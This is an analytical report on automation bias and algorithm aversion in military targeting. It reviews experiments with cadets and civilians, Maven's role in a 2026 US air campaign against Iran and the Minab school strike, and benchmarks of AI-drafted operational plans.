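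### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003 Patriot missiles killed three friendly airmen in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

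The same group, and even the same person, can show both tendencies. If a program is right in 70 of the 100 cases where it disagrees with an analyst, an analyst who never gives way rejects good advice 70 times, and one who always gives way accepts bad advice 30 times. An analyst who gives way at random half the time makes 35 mistakes of the first kind and 15 of the second. Becoming more suspicious of the program in general would only lead the analyst to accept less bad advice and reject more good advice. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the analyst has to tell good advice from bad.

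### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, who were taking a compulsory course in international relations. Of these, 236 completed the survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022.

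Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds per aircraft. The five easier rounds showed enough of the aircraft to determine the answer, but the harder ones could hide one feature completely.

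After the participant gave a first answer, an adviser offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The survey randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through both, and whether its opinion was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

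| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, adviser fully tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |

Kahn and colleagues report overall switching rates of 11.6 percent for the public and 6.5 percent for the cadets in their discussion, but 23 and 14 percent in their summary statistics, and do not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, the cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. The cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, which the young members of the public ignored. Neither group distinguished much between a machine and a human analyst, so the experiment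 partly measures deference to advice of any kind.

The last row of the table understates the danger of wrong advice, because it also counts the rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues looked at only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimate that members of the public followed the advice 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. The cadets' figure is based on only twenty mistakes, and its plausible range is about 4 to 12 percent, but the difference between the groups is probably real.

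Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets did better because of their military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, with about 14 percent answering both quiz questions on it correctly, compared with 0.3 percent in the original public survey. They were also more enthusiastic about AI than the public but less likely to think it more accurate than people. However, once Kahn and colleagues controlled for whether someone was a West Point cadet, a person's background in AI did not predict mistakes.

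A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in the practice rounds, and guessing between two answers gives 50 percent, so many had not learned the task. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting another opinion. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should account for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also answered three years apart, and selection for West Point may favour people who stick to their decisions.

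The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1 percent of trials and the cadets in 44.4 percent, and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 702 people each did five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 percent of them, which gives about 1,580 trials, and the comparison contains 1,592. It therefore seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice. If so, most of the supposed rejections probably came from people who answered correctly, received advice that matched their answer, and kept it. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem because they count only changed answers.

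### The experiments that came before

*The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes an experiment that appears to be the basis for Cummings's 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decisions. The US Navy was designing a Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight, and wanted to know how much a computer should help them choose which missile to send to a new target. Sixty-four engineering students trained for 90 minutes, then chose missiles using a printed table listing missiles and targets. Each student chose once with only the data and once with symbols ranking the three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the top-ranked missile was wrong because the ranking left out intelligence that they had.

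The students decided faster with the ranking, but not significantly more accurately. They were significantly less accurate when the ranking was wrong than when it was right. They often failed to use information they had and the program didn't, although such information is supposed to be the reason for keeping a human in the loop.

Horowitz and Kahn asked whether this varies with people's knowledge of AI. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, using the aircraft task described above. Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among participants with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those in the middle, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which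 people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

The curve shows how often people deferred to the advice, whether or not they were right to. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, a low rate could come from good judgment or stubbornness. There is some evidence of judgment, since among people who had done worst in practice, those who knew more about AI handled its corrections with nearly 70 percent accuracy, compared with about 50 percent for those who knew less. Few participants had much expertise, so the curve is least certain at the high-expertise end. The later comparison with cadets does not confirm the curve, but its statistical model assumed a straight-line effect and could have missed one that rises and then falls. That comparison did change how far the public's error rates can be applied to officers.

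Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the fictional stakes much higher. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, then flew a simulated drone to twelve places. At each place, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had. A robot then gave an opinion that contradicted the participant half the time, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

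In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3 percent of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent initially to 53.8 percent after a disagreement. In the second, 423 Americans taking part online changed theirs in 67.3 percent of such rounds, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. It made no difference whether the students faced a physical robot or a projection. Online, robots that talked with participants were only about three percentage points more persuasive than one that answered in a text box.

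These much higher rates are not directly comparable with the 23 percent in nine countries, because that figure also covers rounds in which the adviser agreed. If the adviser disagreed in about half the rounds, and people rarely changed an answer it had just supported, then people in that survey deferred to it in nearly half of all disagreements.

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and suggest that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed. That would have been hard, because participants never learned who had been right, and the random robot disagreed in six of the twelve rounds. A robot as accurate as the average student, making its mistakes independently, would have disagreed in about five. Participants also gave way mostly when they were unsure. Students who changed their answers had been 49 percent confident in them, compared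 with 66 percent for those who kept theirs. The participants' mistake was to assume that a machine supplied for a task must be good at it, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong. Soldiers have better reasons to assume this about software they receive from their own headquarters.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on a question with no right answer, unlike questions about aircraft and drone targets. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the rest. Afterwards the cadets had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. About six million people would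 die in total if they spared the civilians, and about four million if they spared the soldiers.

The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 48 percent of the cadets changed their choice. It then recommended protecting civilians instead. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time, 28 changed it again, and 16 ended with their original choice. On the first recommendation, the robot was about as persuasive as the human: 49 percent of cadets changed their choice after the robot's advice and 48 percent after the human's.

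Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and being asked the same question three times may itself have prompted some to change their answers. Changing an answer was also not a fault, since each recommendation pointed to a real moral consideration. But judgments about proportionality also require weighing such considerations. If a single written recommendation would change how half the officers in a headquarters weigh civilian lives, choosing the default recommendation is a policy decision, regardless of who approves each strike.

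### Remedies and what they cost

One popular remedy is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues recommend testing a version of this for life-and-death tasks, with a period of deliberation before the advice. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that prompted analytical thinking reduced overtrust. Yet their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its advice, as had the cadets and the public in the aircraft task, and many still deferred to the machine. No group saw the advice first, so the practice may have helped a little. It requires a full human assessment of every target, which is the work the software was supposed to save, but it leaves a useful record of whether the advice changed the person's mind.

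Another option is to withhold the recommendation. After the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings and Guerlain had the software find every missile that could reach the target, without ranking them, and left the choice to the operator. This keeps operators from following a bad ranking, but it also gives up the faster decisions that the ranking had brought. They cite a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which pilots with computer advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Whether to show a recommendation therefore depends on how often it is right, which armed forces seldom know for the place where they are fighting.

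Telling people how uncertain a machine is can help only if the information is accurate. In the experiment, the adviser was described as either fully tested or still in testing, and the cadets nearly halved their switching when testing was incomplete. This didn't help them, because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. The same habit, though sensible, would mislead them if a program were overconfident, like the Air Force's experimental one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make users verify the output, and they warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can also increase misplaced trust.

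More time helps people correct machine advice only if they have evidence to examine. In the nine-country survey, people changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and made the aircraft harder to see, so the effect of time alone is unknown. Holbrook and colleagues let participants think for as long as they liked when the image returned, but the mark was gone and extra time could not bring it back. An officer who has an hour but only a confidence score to examine is in much the same position.

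The argument for a second reviewer is that if two cadets each follow wrong advice 8 percent of the time, and err independently, both will do so in fewer than one case in a hundred. But two officers who look at the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistake. If the second also sees that the first has approved, that approval acts as further advice, and people in these experiments deferred to human advisers about as readily as to machines. To avoid this influence, the second officer would have to judge without knowing the first one's answer. That doubles the work, and if either officer can block a strike, it also increases the number of correct nominations that they reject.

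A headquarters could also put nominations it knows to be false into the queue and count how many the officers refuse, much as the experimenters planted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, which suggests that planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. At two false cases in a hundred, reviewers would lose little working time. But a false case could slip through and become a real strike, so someone further along must know which ones to stop. None of the experiments described here tested this remedy or a second reviewer.

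Kahn and colleagues' results seem to support training as a remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends standards that users must meet before they operate a system. It also compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, and warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. An armed force would be unwise to buy a system with a bad interface and rely on its staff officers to compensate.

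### What an approval is evidence of

All the participants were students or members of the public, although some of the students will soon be officers. Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to perform differently from civilians. That is plausible for a glance at a wing tip but much less so for a judgment that draws on months of intelligence. Nobody died if a participant was wrong, and it is hard to say how real stakes would change people's decisions. Holbrook and colleagues found participants less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, and fear of killing might strengthen that caution. Fear of letting an attacker through could weaken it, as apparently happened on the Vincennes.

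Each participant also worked alone, for a few minutes, on unrelated cases. No superior was asking for more targets, and there was no penalty for refusing the advice. Kahn and colleagues note that orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves would be an organisational failure, not operator bias. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender was following a procedure, so experiments on individual bias can neither explain nor excuse what he did. The experiments also don't cover people who never look because no alert appears, since every participant had to answer in every round. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Such failures to look may be the larger part of the problem in a headquarters that uses a detector to search images.

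Nevertheless, the experiments help show how much an approval proves. Holbrook and colleagues gave participants random advice from a robot. The students kept their answer in 98.8 percent of the rounds in which the robot agreed, and adopted its answer in 58.3 percent of the rounds in which it disagreed. Their final identification therefore matched the robot's in about 79 percent of all rounds, and the same calculation gives about 83 percent for the online experiment. An auditor who saw only the final answers would find that people confirmed the machine about four times out of five, and might conclude that the machine was fairly good and that somebody was checking it.

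In the easier aircraft rounds, participants saw the evidence, could refuse the machine's advice, and had enough information to tell when it was wrong. By the test for delegation, the machine was assisting them and their approval was not nominal, yet some of them still followed wrong advice. The test establishes whether a person had the chance to exercise judgment, but their approval does not show that they used it. An armed force that presents its approval step as a safeguard needs further evidence, such as what the officers thought before they saw the output and how often they refused wrong nominations. The cadets' results are a reason to think that some officers would do well on such a measure, but they do not show how officers would perform late in a shift with a queue of targets waiting.

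## Faster targeting in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 soldiers in 2022 exercises to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 war in Iraq. The soldiers used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven's object detection. US Central Command later used it in Operation Epic Fury, its part of the air war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

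### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco present the result as an acceleration of targeting, but most of the reduction in staff must have come from substitution, meaning tasks that people no longer do. If the 20 soldiers had still performed every task of the 2,000, each would have done the work of a hundred people, and a job that took an hour in 2003 would have had to take 36 seconds. Nobody reads intercepts or compares photographs a hundred times faster than people did then.

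Much of the work that disappeared was probably clerical. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe systems that pass information directly to other military systems, without anyone re-entering it, and that write and send the messages assigning targets to units. The people who remained still chose and approved targets, but faster, so for them the change was acceleration. Some work is harder to classify. For example, a clerk who copied a radar report and a drone report into the same table might have noticed that they put a lorry in two different places. Checking for such conflicts was not part of the clerk's assigned job, so nobody would think to list it among the tasks the software took over.

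The comparison covers staff numbers but not mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the 20 chose targets as well as the 2,000 had. Sensors and networks also improved a great deal between 2003 and 2022, and Maven didn't cause those improvements. The corps was directing artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider attacks by aircraft significantly more complex to plan, so a hundredfold saving in artillery exercises is weak evidence of what could be saved in an air campaign.

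The US military adopted Maven quickly, although the corps' first experiment with it, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By 2025 the platform had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command had licences.

### How a target passes through Maven

Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of friendly and enemy positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, puts the number of inputs at more than 150, while GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Katrina Manson's figure of more than 179. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in Klare's *AI Plays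 Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

From this picture, users build a list of targets, and Maven proposes how to attack each one, including which unit should do it, from what direction and with which munitions. This kind of matching works largely by elimination. Suppose the target is a concrete bunker 400 kilometres away. Artillery can't reach it, and the nearest aircraft carries bombs too small to break the roof, but a second aircraft with heavier bombs could arrive in 40 minutes. The software can compare hundreds of such pairings in the time an officer takes to look up one, but its proposal depends on the building having been correctly recorded as a bunker.

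Commanders can then pick a target and a way of attacking it by clicking on a screen. Analysts, lawyers and commanders still take part, as they did in the older targeting cycle. The Los Angeles Times places Maven between the first intelligence and the later reviews. After an attack, damage reports go back into the platform, and the list changes.

In late 2024, Palantir added Anthropic's language model, Claude, to its platform. Klare writes that users of the combined system can ask for targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, rank them by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of a damage report. According to Manson, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses and recruited other companies.

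Ranking targets by strategic importance goes further than detecting them, because it involves a judgment about what the campaign is for. It is also hard to tell why a language model ranked one site above another. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, discusses a study that rejected some AI methods for targeting because they could not provide a justification for their outputs. One was the random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees and is much easier to explain than a large language model.

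### The scale of the campaign

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at over 13,000, or about 340 a day. Israel had attacked more than 400 targets a day in the opening weeks of its war in Gaza, so the US average had a precedent, but the first day's total was far above both rates.

Both figures come from the side that did the bombing, and they count targets struck. They don't include the number of nominations that reviewers refused, which would be more useful for judging the checks. The White House also said that every target was a legitimate military one. Klare notes that the New York Times and other media documented the destruction of civilian facilities, and the bombing of a school at Minab on the first day alone contradicts the claim.

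A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could have taken longer than that on each target because many worked in parallel and planners had prepared the first day's list beforehand. If "process" in Manson's figures for Maven means something close to "nominate", the campaign's average of 340 targets a day was well below what the platform could handle even without a language model, so aircraft, munitions or people must have limited the pace. After the first day, then, Maven could probably have supplied targets faster than US forces could attack them, and commanders had some freedom to use the spare capacity for checks.

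### The official position and the "accept" button

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut processes that used to take hours or days to seconds. No public evidence shows that Maven launched anything without a human order, so he is probably right that a person made each final decision. But delegation also depends on whether that person could have decided otherwise on the evidence shown, which his statement doesn't address.

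Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea of why the software had picked them. She doesn't place him in the Iran campaign, and one man's habits can't show how a whole command works. He also seems to have been clicking early in the process, before a commander approved any strike. If so, the software determined which targets were nominated, while the decision to attack was still open. The danger is that the next officer will assume he checked the targets he accepted.

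Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In March, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, said it was unclear exactly how far US forces were relying on AI in Iran. Later leaks have clarified this only for parts of the process.

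### An invented example: ten times as many nominations

Suppose the reviewers at a headquarters have a combined 50 hours a day to check nominations. All the figures here are invented. At first they receive 100 nominations a day and have half an hour for each. Ten are false, meaning the target is not lawful, and the reviewers catch eight. Then the headquarters buys a new program that has half the error rate but produces 1,000 nominations a day. The reviewers now have three minutes for each and catch only 40 percent of the false ones.

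| | Old process | Better program, ten times the pace | Better program, old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations a day | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| False nominations | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Caught by reviewers | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| False targets approved | 2 | 30 | 1 |
| False share of approved targets | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

The program is twice as accurate, but reviewers approve 15 times as many false targets each day. Each approved target is also more likely to be false, assuming the reviewers never reject a true one. The last column shows what the same program could have done if the headquarters had kept its old pace.

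To get back to two false targets a day at the faster pace, the reviewers would have to catch 96 percent of the errors, or the program's error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. To make each strike as safe as it was before, the reviewers would need to catch only 58 percent, which they might manage with more staff or with software that checks the evidence for them. The headquarters could also cap nominations at the number its staff can examine.

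A defender of speed could better reply that counting errors per day is unfair to the faster process. If the enemy has 9,000 lawful targets and the war ends once they are gone, the old process needs 100 days and hits 200 false targets along the way, while the fast one needs nine and a half days and hits about 284. The fast process makes fifteen times as many errors per day but less than one and a half times as many over the whole war, and ending the war 90 days sooner may save far more people than the extra errors kill. This argument assumes that the target list is finite. If the staff add barracks, then depots, then the homes of junior officers as the better targets run out, the faster process keeps making 30 mistakes a day.

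### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact.

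There is no final death toll. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) reported at least 175. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, probably because it mistook the total death toll for the number of students. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who objected that only the Iranian regime had confirmed any figure.

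Later counts are lower and closer together. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* still gives 168 but adds that the Minab prosecutor afterwards listed 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) breaks the 156 down into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The news outlet Drop Site, which interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also found at least 156 deaths, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The UN mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two US attacks that day, 22 of them in another town, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. About 156 therefore seems the best estimate, though much of the evidence for it still comes from Iranian officials.

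#### What investigators found

A preliminary US review in early March held the United States responsible. According to ARY News, which relayed a New York Times report, Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's later investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that satellite images had shown the changes at the site for almost a decade. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows bright paint, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that targeting staff use.

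The Pentagon has not published its report. The officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says that the investigation continues. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted to wait until after the elections. In late November ABC Color reported that the conclusions were still unpublished. The closest thing to a public admission came in May, when Cooper linked the explosion to a US attack in testimony to the House of Representatives.

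In September, the UN mission reported that the United States had not met its duty under Article 57 to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission held that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a court would apply. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

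The leaked account, in which one analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, makes it harder to judge whether the people who approved the attack were reckless. If that knowledge never reached them, they may have been careless without being aware of any particular danger. But anyone who approves many targets from a database with old entries knows in general that some entries will be wrong. It is uncertain whether that general awareness is enough to convict a person, and nobody has been charged.

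#### What part AI played

In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and blamed human error. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, likewise considers outdated intelligence the likely cause. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed some of Central Command's staff for relying too much on the AI in Maven. Both accounts can be true. People made the original mistake years before the war by leaving the old entry in the database. Maven then received the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

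Some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its defects, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This may be literally correct, but the problem is then worse than a software fault. The staff at headquarters thought the machine had taken over a check, which would have been substitution, but the company thought the check was the government's job, so neither did it.

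How to classify this case depends on details that are not publicly known: whether a detector ever examined an image of the school, whether a language model ranked the site, whether anyone opened a recent picture before approving the attack, and how long the approval took. If the approvers saw recent images and had time to study them, Maven was assisting people who did their work badly. If they saw only a name, a category and a high rank, they could not have discovered the error, and their approval was nominal on that point.

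### Whether a slower process would have caught the error

The wrong entry went uncorrected from about 2017 until the war, although nobody was being rushed in those years. The analyst's note sat in the wrong system for more than six of them. Doubling the time for each approval would have done little good if the approvers had spent it rereading the same entry. Staffs made terrible mistakes long before Maven, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

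A fresh look at the site could have caught the error. The US military had developed such a review after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Civilian-harm teams mapped who lived and worked around a target, judged whether civilians were present, and proposed less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was never compulsory, but it had become routine. Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because somebody had decided to leave the group out of the planning. The Los Angeles Times adds that it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions. It probably would have, since a playground was visible in commercial images, but a hurried reviewer might have looked only at the compound next door.

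Reviewing the targets again would not have taken very long. At an hour of imagery analysis per target, 25 analysts could have reviewed 1,000 targets in a working week. The United States chose when the war began, and the school was a fixed site, so analysts could have checked it beforehand. However, the UN mission said that US forces had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there. If so, they had some reason to hurry. But even if they had confirmed the commander's presence, they would not have learned from that what the building was or who else was in it.

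Software might have found the error too. After the attack, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that speed and checking are compatible, and that Central Command had bought software for speed but not for checking. However, staff who trusted Maven to catch stale data before it had that ability may now trust it even more, and be less likely to notice what it misses.

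### What commanders do with the time they save

Speed matters most against mobile targets. A crew can drive a missile launcher out of a tunnel, fire and return to cover in perhaps 15 minutes. A staff that needs an hour to respond will bomb an empty road or hit someone else who has since parked there. Against such targets, a faster process can also be more accurate, because the intelligence is more recent when the weapon arrives. Planning for a day of air attacks normally begins 72 hours ahead, and much can change in that time even at a fixed target such as a barracks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want to use AI to shorten this planning time.

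Protecting one's own forces is a second reason for faster targeting, because a launcher that US forces destroy early can't fire at their bases. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report that describes Iran's first attacks on US bases as the most intense sustained aerial attack on American forces since the Second World War. On 1 March a drone killed six Army reservists at a command post in Kuwait. Better warning and thicker walls might have done more to protect them than faster targeting, however, because the drone arrived undetected and soldiers there said that the buildings had no protection against drones.

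Neither argument applies to a school, a depot or a naval headquarters. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, which is a reason to hit many fixed targets at once but not to prepare the target list at the last moment. A staff can spend months verifying a thousand buildings and still attack all of them on one night. According to people involved in the investigation, work on target lists that had taken staffs hours in earlier wars took several minutes in Maven before the attack on Iran.

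Supporters of the technology also argue that machines free people to check more carefully. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco claim that decision support can let fewer people plan faster without losing quality or human judgment. The last column of the invented example shows that this is possible. But they also warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of shells unless resupply speeds up as well, so they evidently expect units to spend the saved time firing. Crifasi regards time as the most compelling measure of AI's value in targeting, but an army that measures only time will count every skipped check as progress. He also wants doctrine to specify the points where a human must intervene.

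Marijan objects that when targeting speeds up, mistakes spread faster too, and that human judgment risks becoming a procedure. The first day in Iran supports her objection. The administration demanded an overwhelming attack, the order shortened the time for finalising targets, and most of the people whose job was to look for civilians had gone. Leaders made all of those choices. Maven did not force them to, but it made the choices easier to carry out, because a staff without it would have needed more people or more time to prepare such a long list of targets. There is too little evidence from the later weeks of the campaign to tell how the time was used.

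Records from inside the headquarters could settle much of this. The most direct measure would be the hours people spend verifying each target before and after a command adopts Maven. If the hours rise, the saved time is going into checks. The refusal rate is misleading on its own. In the invented example, reviewers refuse 8 percent of nominations under the old process and 2 percent under the new one, partly because the program has improved and partly because reviewers now catch half as large a share of its errors. Separating the two would require auditing a random sample of approved targets afterwards, using evidence the approvers did not use, and comparing the results for busy and quiet days. The audit should also treat launchers and buildings separately, since the argument for speed is much stronger for launchers.

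The Pentagon's report on Minab could at least show how long people looked at one target and what information they had. A defence bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completing the investigation, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release. The House deadline is weak because the Pentagon decides when the investigation is complete.

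## Operational planning by AI models and agents

Besides choosing targets, a headquarters' staff plan which forces will move, attack or wait over the coming days. Software can now draft such plans in seconds. Mistakes in a plan are harder to identify than mistakes about a target, such as whether a building is a school, because two competent staffs may write quite different plans for the same battle and both may work.

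### How a staff plans

Suppose a brigade receives an order to cross a river before enemy reinforcements arrive. Its staff start with mission analysis, listing the tasks the order states or implies, the limits on what the brigade may do, the facts they can rely on, the assumptions they must make, and what the commander still needs to find out. Next they develop several courses of action, perhaps an attack over the bridge in the town, a pontoon crossing upstream, and a delay until aircraft have cut the enemy's road. They test each one in a wargame, where some officers play the enemy and answer every move. They may find that the only track to the pontoon site lies within range of enemy guns. The staff then compare the remaining plans, and the commander chooses one.

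Software can do part of the work at every step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) sets out a design for automating the planning phase from mission analysis to the final decision. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish system that produces thousands of possible actions for a battalion during a battle. It evaluates them with force ratios and rates of advance, taken partly from field manuals, and uses the results to generate better ones. A model can also check plans, as in *WARBENCH* (2026), where a language model grades courses of action against legal criteria that experts wrote. But if the same model drafts the plan and plays the enemy, a move that the draft doesn't account for will probably be missing from the wargame too.

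Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine each stage of the 72-hour planning cycle for air operations. Staff spend about 12 hours on guidance, 24 on developing targets, 30 on matching weapons and aircraft to them, and six on writing the orders, with some overlap. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see the most promise for AI in scheduling aircraft and tankers, which resembles the scheduling that parcel companies already automate, and in filling in the long, rigidly formatted orders. They expect AI to assemble the information planners need to decide which weapon suits a target, but not to replace the planners' judgment. The US Air Force has nevertheless tested software on a very similar task.

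### What models leave out

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US military. Each model read ten to twelve documents about a fictional crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another model then graded the brief against yes-or-no requirements written by planning experts. The experts wrote 1,257 requirements across ten crises.

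The best model got 62 percent of the items right. On average, the models met 58 percent of requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to make a judgment that no document stated. They did better at listing constraints (72 percent) than at working out what information the commander would need (31 percent). In one crisis scenario, American forces protect Cuban civilians while preparing to overthrow the government if ordered. A good brief warns the commander to keep these missions separate, because mixing them would make the protection look like a pretext for invasion.

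About six in ten failures were omissions. An officer may recognise a false statement, but nothing in the text shows that a warning is missing. Each brief also contained three to five specific mistakes, about two of them critical. The experts' list of mistakes included treating a moderately confident attribution as confirmed.

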